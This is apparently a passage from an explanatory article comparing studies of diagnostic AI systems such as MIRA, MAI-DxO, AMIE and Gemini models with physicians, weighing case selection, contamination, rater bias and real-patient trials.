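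The gap of 60 points or more is much larger than MIRA's 10, but the physicians' low score is mostly due to the cases. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard to diagnose, and many involve diseases that a general physician may never see. The physicians also had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, which a doctor would normally consult for such a patient. The specialists in the MIRA study, who were diagnosing common conditions, scored 78.1%.

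The percentages cover different sets of cases. MAI-DxO's 85.5% is for all 304, while the clinicians' results are for a test set of 56. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) also reports MAI-DxO's results on those 56, which are the fairer comparison.

A peer-reviewed version followed in October 2026. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system was more accurate than generalist physicians and had lower estimated test costs on two sets of cases, again in simulation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate on complex cases. This claim is more modest than the fourfold difference in the 2025 figures but doesn't contradict it.

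Of this design's features, counting costs would have helped the MIRA study most. MIRA's referees worried that its accuracy came from ordering extra blood tests, and a price on each test would have let readers compare accuracy with spending. This design's costs are still estimates, however, and they leave out any harm from following up a false alarm.

A model tested on published cases may have already read the answers in training. The developers of MAI-DxO tested it on one new case the day it appeared, 26 June 2025, but one case is too few to show whether this affects accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on more cases, and it scored 79.8% on those from before its training ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

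### AMIE and the quality of treatment plans

*Nature* published *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), a study of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), alongside the MIRA study. AMIE has one agent that talks with the patient and another that works out a treatment plan from clinical guidelines. Actors played patients in 100 written scenarios, each with three visits, and communicated by text chat with AMIE or one of 21 primary care physicians.

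The main outcome was how specialists rated the quality of the plan. The Decoder reports that AMIE's overall plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), reports that specialists preferred the reasoning behind AMIE's plans more often than the reasoning behind the physicians', but rated the two equal in about half of the cases.

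Several plans can be reasonable for one patient, so specialists' ratings of a plan depend more on the raters and their standard than a check of whether a diagnosis matches a hospital record does. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), the standard included UK guidelines, but the physicians worked in India and Canada. A referee asked in the peer review file whether this was fair to them.

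Another referee read two sample scenarios and found one physician's behaviour "highly questionable". In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the physician had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The specialists in the MIRA study also seem to have taken shortcuts. If doctors take more shortcuts with simulated patients than with real ones, any AI will look better by comparison.

The AMIE study has the clear advantage of using more physicians. If each scenario went to one physician, each physician handled about five scenarios, while each of MIRA's specialists handled 78 cases. With the correlation of 0.02 used earlier as an illustration, differences between doctors would widen AMIE's margin of error by about 4% and MIRA's by 59%.

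### What happened when AMIE got a newer model

AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already old when the article appeared. One referee asked whether AMIE's abilities came from its specialised design or just from the underlying language model. In response, Google's team tested the system with parts removed or replaced.

They compared three models: the original Gemini 1.5 Flash, the version they had trained further for AMIE, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash without extra training. Each ran with a simple prompt, with one of AMIE's two main components, or with both. A language model played the patients and another rated the results. The table gives the share of 300 visits with a favourable rating:

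| Rated item | Gemini 1.5 Flash, simple prompt | AMIE as tested with physicians | Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash with AMIE's components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 87.7% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Asking about family history | 64.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitoring and adjusting treatment | 67.0% | 73.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |

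The newer model with a simple prompt did better than the complete AMIE system on all four items. Adding AMIE's components to the newer model helped with monitoring but slightly lowered the ratings for diagnosis and planning.

The rater in this experiment was itself Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. It also rated AMIE's plans much lower than the human specialists did, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact percentages.

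A multiple-choice test about medicines gave a similar result. The team wrote the questions, and pharmacists revised them and chose the correct answers. On the half based on US drug labels, AMIE scored 59.0% and plain Gemini 1.5 Flash 48.1% when neither had access to the labels. When the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, AMIE scored 74.0% and the plain model 73.1%, so AMIE's advantage fell from about 11 points to about 1.

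The 11-point difference is probably an overestimate, because the team had selected questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong when it couldn't see the label. Pharmacists then edited the questions, but the selection would still have tended to lower Gemini 1.5 Flash's score. The selection didn't directly affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AMIE's design made almost no difference with that model.

Cheng-Kuang Wu, a referee who signed his reports, concluded that newer models appeared to be "the primary driver of performance gains on clinical tasks". Another referee asked whether newer models had already replaced AMIE. Google's later work fits this view. For a study with real patients, its team used Gemini 2.5 without specialised medical training but kept a structured sequence of prompts.

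### What this suggests for MIRA

MIRA also has two kinds of components. Some guide the model's thinking, such as the Plan tool and the instructions about the order of steps. A newer model might work just as well without these. Others connect the model to the hospital's records, and even a much better model would need them to order a blood test. The Decoder makes a similar distinction and predicts that the connections will stay useful.

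MIRA's team didn't publish an experiment like Google's, so it's unclear how much of the 87.8% came from GPT-4o alone. The Decoder also lists o1-preview as one of MIRA's models but doesn't explain how MIRA used it. If o1-preview handled the planning, for example, part of MIRA's performance came from a model with stronger reasoning than GPT-4o.

Researchers could run MIRA's 574 cases with GPT-4o and a current model, each with and without Plan. If AMIE's results carry over to MIRA, the current model would score higher and Plan would add little to its score. But AMIE's test involved conversation and treatment plans, while MIRA also had to choose from hundreds of tests and work with missing results, so planning might remain useful for longer in MIRA.

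### Newer models on the same hospital's records

In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (November 2026), Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues describe a diagnostic test similar to part of the MIRA experiment. They built it from 10,000 MIMIC-IV admissions with 19 conditions, including all eight used in that experiment. An AI agent starts with the main complaint and uses five tools to read the history, request examination findings, and order laboratory tests, scans and other studies. If the hospital never did a test, the tool reports it as unavailable, much as MIRA's did.

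Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, diagnosed 87.9% of the cases correctly (95% confidence interval 87.2 to 88.5%). It had only a system prompt and the five tools, and its reasoning was set to the minimum. Most of the other models scored between 82% and 84%, and Qwen3.5 2B, a very small open-weight model, scored 51.3%.

Gemini's 87.9% is close to MIRA's 87.8% only by coincidence. Gemini's task was easier in that it chose from a list of the 19 possible diagnoses and could read the written history instead of questioning a patient. But it had more diseases to tell apart, and appendicitis and cholecystitis made up only 12% of its cases, compared with 48% of MIRA's 574. No physicians took the same test, so there is no way to know whether a specialist would have scored higher or lower than Gemini.

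The results do show that a simple set-up with a recent model can work through MIMIC-IV records with high accuracy. They are also relevant to the argument about over-testing. When Schwethelm and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reason for longer, it made about half as many tool calls (3.7 per case instead of 7.2), and its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.2%.

In pancreatitis, the share of cases in which it obtained at least one result from every relevant group of blood tests fell from 79% to 47%. A model can therefore become more accurate while ordering fewer tests, so it is more plausible that MIRA could have managed with fewer blood values. Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, also requested less with its reasoning switched on, but its accuracy fell by one point.

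### Studies with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients in a primary care practice at the same Boston hospital between April and November 2025. One hundred adults described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their clinicians received the conversation and a summary before the visit.

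A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, though statistically the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records for the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%.

Evaluators who didn't know which work was AMIE's found no significant difference between its list of diagnoses and the clinicians'. They also rated the treatment plans as similarly appropriate and safe, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had access to AMIE's conversation, but AMIE had no access to the examination.

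This study partly answers the "perfect historian" objection to MIRA's simulated patient, because AMIE took its histories from real patients. But clinic staff had already decided that these patients didn't need emergency care, and each had a single complaint, spoke English as a main language and could use a computer. The study also excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy. Someone who arrives by ambulance, confused and short of breath, would be much harder to interview.

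The researchers measured safety, satisfaction and the quality of the diagnoses. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation with AMIE. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so the researchers couldn't test whether using it made anyone healthier.

OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested their tool AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The tool checks a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they reported feeling better.

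Penda's experience also shows how important it is to fit a tool into the working day. An earlier system based on fixed decision trees worked poorly for the variety of problems clinicians saw. After trying an early AI assistant, the clinics still had to find a way to warn clinicians at important moments without showing so many warnings that people ignored them. This problem has not yet come up with MIRA because no clinician has worked alongside it.

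Newer trials include *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which ran in the US from November 2025 to May 2026. It randomly assigned people to a specialised AI agent or a chatbot with minimal instructions and compared how well each prepared them for an appointment. The results are useful for deciding how to build such a tool, but the trial didn't compare AI with physicians or test diagnosis.

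Better diagnoses don't guarantee better health, and trials have trouble measuring both. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes such as diagnostic error are easier to link to the AI, while outcomes such as death matter more to patients but have many other causes. The Penda study, for example, found a clear effect on errors but no clear effect on how patients felt.

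A physician with a good AI system may not do as well as the system alone. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier study with six written cases, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of those with conventional resources. Google's team cites a study of complex heart cases with a better result, in which general cardiologists improved their management in 64% of cases with AMIE's help and did worse in 3%.

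### The studies side by side

The results below should not be used to rank the systems, because the percentages measure different things. A higher percentage may only mean that the cases were easier or the scoring more generous. The gaps between AI and physicians aren't comparable either, since they depend on who the physicians were and what help they could use. A fair ranking would require testing every system on the same new cases under the same rules.

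| System | Source of cases | Who gathered the information | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 311 selected hospital records, eight conditions | MIRA, from a simulated patient and the record | Four specialists | Correct diagnosis: 87.8% against 78.1% |
| o1 | 76 randomly chosen emergency records | Hospital staff | Two internists | Diagnosis on list at triage: 67% against 50% and 55% |
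| MAI-DxO (2025) | 304 difficult published cases | MAI-DxO, from a gatekeeper model | Physicians, on a 56-case test set | Correct diagnosis: up to 85.5% against 20% |
| AMIE, simulation | 100 written scenarios | AMIE, from actors | 21 primary care physicians | Appropriate first-visit plan: 95% against 72% |
| AMIE, clinic | 100 real patients | AMIE, from the patients | The patients' clinicians | Diagnosis on AMIE's list: 90%; lists of similar quality |
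| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10,000 selected hospital records, 19 listed conditions | The model, from the record | None | Correct diagnosis: 87.9% |
| AI Consult | Almost 40,000 clinic visits | Clinicians | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
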